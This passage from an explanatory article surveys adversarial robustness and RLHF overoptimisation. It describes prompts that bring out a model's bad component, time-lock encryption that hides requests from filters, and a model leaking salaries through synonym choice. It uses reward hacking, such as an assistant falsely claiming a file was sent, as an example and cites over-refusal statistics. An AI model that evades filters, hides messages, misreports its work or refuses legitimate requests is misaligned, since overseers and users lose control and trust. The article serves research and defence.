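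Ziegler also thought the task was the wrong kind because a weak classifier can miss an injury just by not understanding the sentence. A bigger model would fix many of these benign failures without teaching anyone much about alignment. One reader of his post found that GPT-3 correctly flagged the exploding eyes when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was expected because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the useful test was how easily someone could find a new failure in GPT-3. For later work, Ziegler wanted tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, so that the model could avoid it by not doing something.

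The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, but only weak evidence that it is unachievable. Later results support the same conclusion. A repeated search broke even the models that Kim and colleagues had trained to avoid a single word. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, although the best defences took much longer to break than before.

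### A bad component that a prompt can bring out

Some theorists have tried to prove that no amount of effort will be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$\mathbb P=\alpha\,\mathbb P_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb P_+$$

The weight α of the bad component can be as small as one likes, as long as it isn't zero. An attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad component. Each sentence is more typical of that component than of the other, so it shifts the model's predictions towards bad continuations, much as a detective shifts suspicion towards one suspect with each clue. If β measures how strongly an average sentence tells the two apart, the attacker can bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad component's with a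 prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. The logarithm makes this short. With α at two in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, three sentences are enough, and those values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than two sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add less than one.

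They tried this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Since they couldn't extract a bad component from it, they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. Based on their measurements, they also conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would raise β and shorten the prompt.

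The theorem applies only if the bad component behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable however long the text becomes. A small chance of bad output is not enough. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence one time in a billion, at random, whatever came before. The probability of n bad sentences in a row is 10 to the power of −9n, which eventually falls below any fixed α. This model therefore has no bad component in the required sense, and no prompt can make it worse. A real model's bad behaviour may resemble these random slips, or it may resemble a consistent character that a prompt can bring out. Jailbreaks in which a user asks the model to play a villain suggest that it has often been closer to a consistent character.

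Wolf and colleagues point out that a developer could still remove the bad component completely, limit the length of prompts, or control the model's internal activations while it runs. A two-sentence limit would make most assistants useless, which leaves removing the component or controlling activations.

### Requests that a filter can't recognise

The mail assistant's developer might give up on making the model safe and put a filter in front of it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work if it runs much faster than the model. Their proof hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking message:

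1. The attacker encrypts the request with a key that is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve and that extra processors can't speed up.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. A language model makes random choices whenever it writes, so the attacker has one write an ordinary message and uses these bits to make the choices.
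3. The target model works backwards from the message to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

The puzzle asks for the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by a number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q:

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

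Anyone who knows p and q can shorten the calculation by first reducing the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With a 2,048-bit n and a billion squarings, the attacker needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters with more computing power. Even a polynomial-time filter that is slower than the model fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and only it holds the matching private key. Filters on outputs can also fail, because a model working against its owners could encode the salaries in its choice of synonyms and the reply would look normal.

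The theorems prove that such models exist, but the models in the proofs are contrived. Nobody has shown that an ordinary model decodes messages like these, and most of the constructions need a model built to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. In a milder and already familiar version of the problem, a small filter may not be able to process a language that the large model behind it handles well.

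### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

All but one of these filtering results rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. One well-known assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation the same month.

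Instead of that hypothesis, Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption exist. Under these assumptions, an attacker can't succeed in polynomial time or, for the puzzles, much faster than intended. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow to violate these assumptions. One that took 2 to the power of n/log₂ n steps would need about 2 to the power of 100 for n = 1,000. Methods for factoring large numbers have been faster than exponential for decades, and cryptographers responded by using larger numbers.

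The refutation did remove one possible reason to believe that one-way functions exist. Quantum Zeitgeist's *One way functions linked to computational limits and state generation* describes research, done while the hypothesis was still widely held, that connected it to the existence of one-way functions. They may well exist anyway. A large quantum computer would also break the time-lock puzzle above, although newer puzzles rest on a different problem that researchers expect to withstand one.

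The exception needs no assumption about which problems are hard to compute. If the attacker and the model share a secret random string as long as the hidden request, the attacker can use it as a one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computation can break. No future algorithm will therefore let an outside filter detect the request. Each string works for only one message, but the attacker may need only one.

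### What the theorems leave open

Both sets of theorems limit what can be done from outside a model. The proofs don't rule out that a filter with access to the weights could find the key or the decoding routine. They also assume that innocent messages vary a great deal. If the office let outsiders choose only from a menu of 20 fixed requests, an attacker could hide almost nothing in them. Ball and colleagues note that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so a mail server can still block the payroll file as an attachment.

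A guarantee for a narrow property of the model itself also remains possible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves one for corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of whether an agent will let a person turn it off. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The paper extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, and to goals learned imperfectly.

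That is the kind of narrow, easily stated property that Christiano's argument calls for. The difficulty is then showing that a trained network has these goals. Nayebi measures how well the agent has learned each goal by mean squared error, which averages over inputs. A small average still allows large errors on rare inputs, so a developer would need other evidence that the goals hold there.

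## Which set applies when the adversary is the model being trained?

Ordinary training can search for weak spots without a human attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Training then adjusts the main model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, training makes that kind more common, just as it does with good outputs. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

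Suppose the mail assistant's reward model has learned that people like replies that report success. "I've sent the file to the accountants" will then score well whether or not the assistant has sent anything. If one reply in 1,000 falsely makes this claim, and the false replies outscore honest ones, training will reinforce them.

The reward model's inputs are the policy's outputs, so its uncertainty set is the set of outputs that training can reach. This set depends on where the policy starts, how long training runs and how tightly the developer restricts the policy. An error in the reward model, however large, does harm only if training reaches an output it affects, but even a rare error can then come to dominate the policy's behaviour.

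### Main systems and helpers

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI distinguished the main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, such as reward models, that help train or check it. It argued that weaknesses in helpers are the bigger concern. An aligned main system that outsiders can trick still has the right aims, and a capable enough one might repair itself. But if training exploits a weak helper, the main system may end up with the wrong aims.

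FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper, and how strong its incentive would be:

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
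| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, but the incentive column has a clear rationale. Reinforcement learning directly maximises the reward model's score, whereas imitation only has to match a set of examples. An auditing tool supplies no training signal if developers use it once at the end. If they change the training and try again after every failed audit, they introduce some pressure to fool the tool.

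Part of the evidence that helpers will stay exploitable came from the board game Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. They estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would, so they were most interested in alignment methods that tolerate exploitable helpers.

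The Go adversary had no limit on how strangely it could play, but a policy in RLHF usually starts out behaving sensibly, and its developers can monitor and constrain it.

### Renewing the feedback

In the discussion that followed, one reader replied that RLHF needs a reward model that is right, on average, about what the current policy produces, not about every input. If people keep comparing fresh outputs, an exploit will appear among them, people will mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. Each round of feedback makes a little more optimisation safe. On this view, a fragile reward model means developers need more human labels, and training degrades gradually instead of failing.

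The reply assumes that people recognise the exploit when they see it. A rater who never checks the outbox will approve "I've sent the file" whether or not the file was sent. Correcting every exploit separately could also require an impractical number of labels. And once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it. The reader answered that exploits of a reward model should be fairly harmless and should appear early, so companies would have commercial reasons to fix them. That is plausible for gibberish that scores well, but less so for outputs that look good to a busy rater.

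*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of renewed feedback. It used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people and treated that model's scores as the truth. In each round, the large model compared new outputs on 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained against the smaller model.

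After one round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended with negative true scores, but after four rounds, policies that moved equally far kept positive scores. The gains levelled off after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained in every version. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones.

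The original model was the most reliable starting point for the policy in each round. Policies that carried on from the previous round's model didn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. This favours a cautious procedure from the same discussion, which rolls the policy back after each round of corrections and repeats the training with the improved reward model.

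Renewed feedback helped about as the reader predicted, at least for a policy with only 410 million parameters. The simulation couldn't test the main worry about people, because its judge was right by definition.

### The KL penalty

Developers also limit how far the policy can move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives output y the probability π₀(y), and the trained policy gives it π(y), the divergence for a single prompt is

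$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model seldom produced. The unit is the nat. Training then maximises the reward model's score r̂ minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

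The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{\hat r(y')/\lambda}}$$

It starts from the original probabilities and shifts them towards high-scoring outputs. If one output scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 when λ = 1 and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.1.

A developer can also optimise without any further training, by sampling n outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. Ignoring ties, let u be an output's percentile in the starting model's distribution of scores, from 0 to 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

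$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.835 nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples moves the policy by 5.9 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 moves it by 10.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality along the way, again with a large reward model in place of people. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

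$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where α and β are fitted constants. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, although the reward model's own score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

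A KL figure alone doesn't determine which policies training can reach. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits an error in the reward model. Choosing the best of 16 samples can make that output at most 16 times as common, or 1.6% of outputs. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.835 nats, and a policy limited only by that figure could produce the exploit 36% of the time. Gao and colleagues likewise caution against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Developers also tend to average the divergence over prompts, so a policy can barely change on most prompts and change a lot on a few.

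### Which reward errors the penalty covers

Penalising the policy for moving is mathematically the same as preparing for the worst reward function in a certain set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out what that set contains. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates output y, so that the true reward is r̂(y) − Δ(y). Then

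$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big\}=\max_\pi\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta]$$

$$\mathcal R=\Big\{\Delta:\ \sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\le1\Big\}$$

The reason is that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. For any error Δ in the set,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}}{\pi(y)}\right]\le\lambda\ln\sum_y\pi_0(y)e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\le0$$

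The loss from the error therefore never exceeds the penalty. The two are equal when Δ(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which means the reward model overestimates the reward most for the outputs whose probability training raised by the largest factor.

This gives the developer a lower bound on the policy's true reward. If λ = 1 and a policy that has moved by 1.835 nats scores 3 on average, its true reward is at least 1.165 for every error in the set.

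A reward model that overrates a few outputs and is exactly right about the rest is outside the set, because the sum then exceeds 1. To be in the set, a model that overrates some outputs must underrate others enough to offset this. With λ = 1, for example, the set includes a model that overrates one output in 1,000 by 4.5 points and underrates all the others by 0.1.

The same inequality still gives a floor for errors outside the set, but the floor is lower by λ times the logarithm of the sum. Overrating one output in 1,000 by 4.5 points, with no underrating elsewhere, lowers the floor by less than 0.1. Overrating it by 20 points lowers the floor by 13. The penalty therefore protects well against rare errors of moderate size but poorly against rare, enormous ones. A larger λ covers bigger errors but keeps the policy closer to where it started.

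The floor also doesn't guarantee any improvement. Under the worst error for the best policy, all outputs are equally good, so the starting model would have done just as well.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a related result for entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for varying its actions rather than for staying close to a starting model. In their result, the set of reward functions depends on the policy, so the imagined adversary can see which situations the policy visits and reduce the reward there. They concluded that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward function used in training. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by measuring divergence from a proper starting distribution.

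*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any collection of reward functions, some single reward makes entropy-regularised training produce the robust policy. The proof constructs that reward from the logarithm of the robust policy, so a developer who is worried about particular reward errors still has to solve the robust problem first. A developer who tunes λ only to keep training stable has chosen a set of reward errors without considering which errors are likely.

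### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The sum that defines the set is then infinite for every λ, so the penalty provides no floor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a policy's score is heavy-tailed, some other policy has an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the first.

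For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. For errors above a million points, that chance is 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises that chance to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average and moves by only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so its true quality has hardly changed. If the chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would take about 10 nats.

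Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy by 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 points. A better search might find more, and future reward signals may be heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

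Light tails aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality indefinitely. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, probably because errors depend on quality. For example, if a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, its highest scores will go to mediocre outputs.

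One remedy is to cap the reward, which rules out extreme errors but also gives the same reward to all real outcomes beyond the cap. A trading agent would then have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both were beyond the cap.

Another option is to change the measure of distance. The analysis by Brekelmans and colleagues covers a family of divergences that includes (up to a factor of two) the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π₀ under the new policy, minus 1. By this measure, choosing the best of 16 samples moves the policy by about 7, while the manoeuvre with million-point errors moves it by about 100 million. A chi-squared limit would therefore block that manoeuvre, although errors with infinite variance could still get through.

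A developer can also write down the uncertainty set as a handful of reward models and train on the lowest score any of them gives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tried this with the reward models from successive rounds. The results improved a great deal when they increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round came close to those of their best method, which was retraining on all the data. Taking the lowest score can't help when every model in the set overrates the same output.

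### How far the data lets a policy move

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much harder. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, people supply M comparisons before training, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

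$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A budget above ln(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise this limit any further. With p = 1, this threshold is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data less than doubles the useful budget and raises the greatest possible gain by 37%.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its verdicts. For the smallest model, the best true reward grew in line with the square root of ln M, which accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M and only 57.1% for M. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. The fit still accounted for 95.1% of the variation when random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

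With comparisons collected in advance, each extra nat requires nearly three times as many, which is the kind of growth the reader's critics feared. Renewed feedback, in the form of fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs, might avoid this growth, but the theory doesn't yet cover data collected that way. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, so it leaves out heavy tails.

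### Robust preference training

The reader in the FAR.AI discussion also suggested that direct preference optimization (DPO) would remove the problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy and treats λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward for y. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$\ell=-\ln s\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),\qquad s(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}}$$

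In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), methods of this kind overoptimised anyway. With GPT-4 as the judge, their win rates followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Models commonly game a judge by writing longer answers, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Distributionally robust versions replace the average loss over the recorded comparisons with the worst average loss over an ambiguity set of similar distributions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this approach for DPO as protection against changes in who is asking, in what language and when. It warns that labels may be systematically wrong, that the chosen distance may not match what people consider similar, and that caution can reduce average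 usefulness. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) also describes earlier robust methods as often too conservative or too computationally demanding, and instead applies KL and chi-squared sets to short spans of text.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) deals with unreliable rankings. For each list of candidate answers, the adversary may shift a limited share of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other. A list of eight answers has 40,320 possible rankings, but the worst is always the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so sorting the list finds it. The method kept most of its performance with clean labels and did better than ordinary training with noisy ones.

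These methods mainly address mislabelled comparisons and unfamiliar prompts. If nobody compared a false "I've sent the file" with an honest reply, reweighting the recorded comparisons won't add that pair. A developer would still need to limit how far the policy moves and have somebody check the outbox to see whether the file was sent.

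## How much capability does robustness cost?

In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem, the price of robustness is a single number, the percentage of packed value given up. For an AI developer, robustness can have at least four drawbacks. Training the mail assistant to resist hostile emails may make it write worse replies or refuse the head of payroll's legitimate request. Adding a second model that reads every message takes extra computation, and another three months of testing would leave the office with the old version for that time. A defence can reduce one of these drawbacks while making another worse, so "almost no loss of accuracy" means little until somebody has checked the other three.

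Many published figures also measure the capability lost to safety training in general, rather than to robustness. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually undisguised ones, and may add no robustness. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested three models that never fully complied with any of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request, still succeeded on 88% to 99% of them. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B further safety training on ordinary harmful requests, PAIR's success rate rose from 88% to 98%.

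### A task in which accuracy has to fall

The best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy dates from when most research was on images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier does best by relying on that average.

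An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that it points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it. The weak features are useful together because their independent errors mostly cancel, which is also why a small budget Γ is enough against independent errors. Both the weak features and the small budget fail when an attacker can push all the errors in the same direction.

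No classifier can escape the trade-off in this task. In ordinary data, the strong feature and the weak ones disagree 5% of the time, and the weak ones are right. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and the strong one is right. An attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary disagreement, so the classifier has to treat both alike. If it sides with the strong feature in a share q of disagreements, and the weak features are numerous enough to count as exact, then

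$$\text{ordinary accuracy}=1-0.05q,\qquad\text{accuracy under attack}=0.95q$$

With q = 0.2, the classifier's accuracy is 99% on ordinary inputs and 19% under attack. With q = 1, it is 95% in both cases. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under attack. More data can't remove this tradeoff, because it would remain even if the exact probabilities were known.

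Tsipras and colleagues also measured the cost on CIFAR-10 photographs at several widths of the ℓ∞ ball:

| Radius used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Each doubling of the radius slightly more than doubled the loss of ordinary accuracy. But on handwritten digits, a radius of 0.1 caused no loss, and when training images were scarce, robust training could even improve ordinary accuracy.

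*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. Its fitted formula implies that fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third as large a change to the image as fooling one with 60% accuracy. These were ordinary classifiers without defences, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any defence reduces accuracy.

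### Why it may not be a law

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are not like this task. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.21, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 8/255. In their other three datasets, the smallest distance was at least three times the radius, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

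If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving each image the label of the nearest class, because no change smaller than r will change the label. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move every weak feature far enough to make one class look like the other.

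The nearest-class classifier can't be built because it requires every picture that belongs to each class. Yang and colleagues used it only to show that a robust and accurate classifier exists, and they attributed the observed losses to training methods. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Yang and colleagues also added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one robust method for classifying photographs of house numbers. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. Since both improved, that method had not yet reached an unavoidable trade-off. Lack of data may also contribute to the losses. Both papers cite work by Schmidt and colleagues on a task in which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary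 learning, although unlimited data would allow both.

The gaps in these datasets are between existing photographs, but an attacker can produce images that appear in no dataset. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, some no longer clearly showed the labelled class, yet Yang and colleagues' definition of robustness still requires the original label for them. How much accuracy a model must lose therefore depends on the uncertainty set. Robustness may not inherently reduce accuracy if the ball is small enough, but it must if the ball is large enough. The loss also depends on the kind of set. Robey and colleagues' probabilistic version reduced accuracy by half a point instead of ten, but it offered no protection against an attacker.

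These networks are tiny by current standards. The reasoning carries over to language models better than the percentages do.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects models that reason at length before answering. They further trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One version of the data included a long chain of reasoning before each answer, while the other gave every question the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

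| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then, instead, safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered capability by more than reasoning training had raised it. Perhaps the model had learned to stop thinking early. Length can't be the full explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability.

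The loss in capability also varied between models and had little to do with the gain in safety. Training on the long-reasoning data lowered one model's score on the science questions by about 1 percentage point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered another model's score by 8 points, and that model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. Other researchers have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

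No attacker took part in these tests. The harmful questions were plain ones, and the score was an average over them, so the lost accuracy didn't buy protection over any uncertainty set. The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) makes this explicit. If J is a model's reasoning score, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\{0,\ J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}$$

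This depends only on reasoning scores, so a model can have a high tax and still give in to the first jailbreak it meets.

Training aimed at attackers doesn't necessarily sacrifice more capability. Yeo and colleagues taught models to state the intention behind a request before answering it, using only 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones. PAIR's success rate fell to 19%, 22% and 40% on the three models. They report that the models kept their general capabilities and refused fewer harmless requests than under rival defences. The models gained resistance to particular attacks run for a limited number of iterations, such as three for PAIR or 200 for an adaptive search, and the adaptive search still succeeded 49% of the time on one model.

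In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) defended a model against an attacker who has downloaded it and can switch off the neurons responsible for refusals. They switched off those neurons themselves, a few at a time, while retraining the model to refuse without them. They too report that the model largely kept its general capabilities, but their threat model excluded attackers who retrain the model. Protection against perturbed embeddings has sometimes reduced capability much more. In Fu and Wang's tests, one model's win rate fell from 91% to 16%.

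### Over-refusal

A model can be relatively safe without refusing many harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) analyzed over 7 million responses from 21 models with published weights to four collections of test prompts. The share of harmless prompts that a model refused had almost no correlation with the share of toxic prompts it answered harmfully (r = −0.032). On one of the collections, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and answered 11.7% of toxic ones harmfully.

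This result contrasts with the correlation of 0.89 that *Blind Refusal* cites. With 21 models, the new result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two results came from different models and different scoring. Al Hasan and Biswas also used two language models as judges, which agreed well about refusals but much less about harmful answers.

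Even if the true correlation were zero, a model might still have to refuse more to become safer. A careful developer's model can beat a careless developer's on both measures even when both developers face this trade-off, so a comparison across models mixes the trade-off with differences in skill. The audit also involved no search for attacks, so like the safety tax it measures safety training in general. The audit is good evidence that a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, and that some developers could reduce over-refusal without making their models less safe.

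Changing one model while keeping everything else the same shows the trade-off more clearly. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) did this in *Constitutional Adapters*, using small add-ons (adapters) for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained one adapter on synthetic stories and advice in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then subtracted a second adapter, trained on similar documents about careful work with no ethical content. The result is a few hundred thousand numbers, and the developer can adjust how strongly they affect the model while it is running.

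On the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters raised the defence's success rate against attacks that build up over several messages by about 30 percentage points. They also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points. Those prompts were designed to look dangerous, so the increase would probably be smaller in an ordinary office. General knowledge and mathematics hardly suffered, but coding and the use of software tools got somewhat worse. Tool use matters more than school mathematics for an assistant that sends files and edits spreadsheets.

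Increasing the adapter's strength improved defence but also led to more refusals, a trade-off that the comparison of 21 models couldn't show. The adapter trained only on careful work led to fewer refusals and more successful attacks. The protection covers a list of known attack methods, including some that adapt to the model's answers. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test attackers who can see the adapter and optimise against it.

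An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one collection, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Another Llama model refused to respond to a message that only expressed pride in being Jewish.

### Computation

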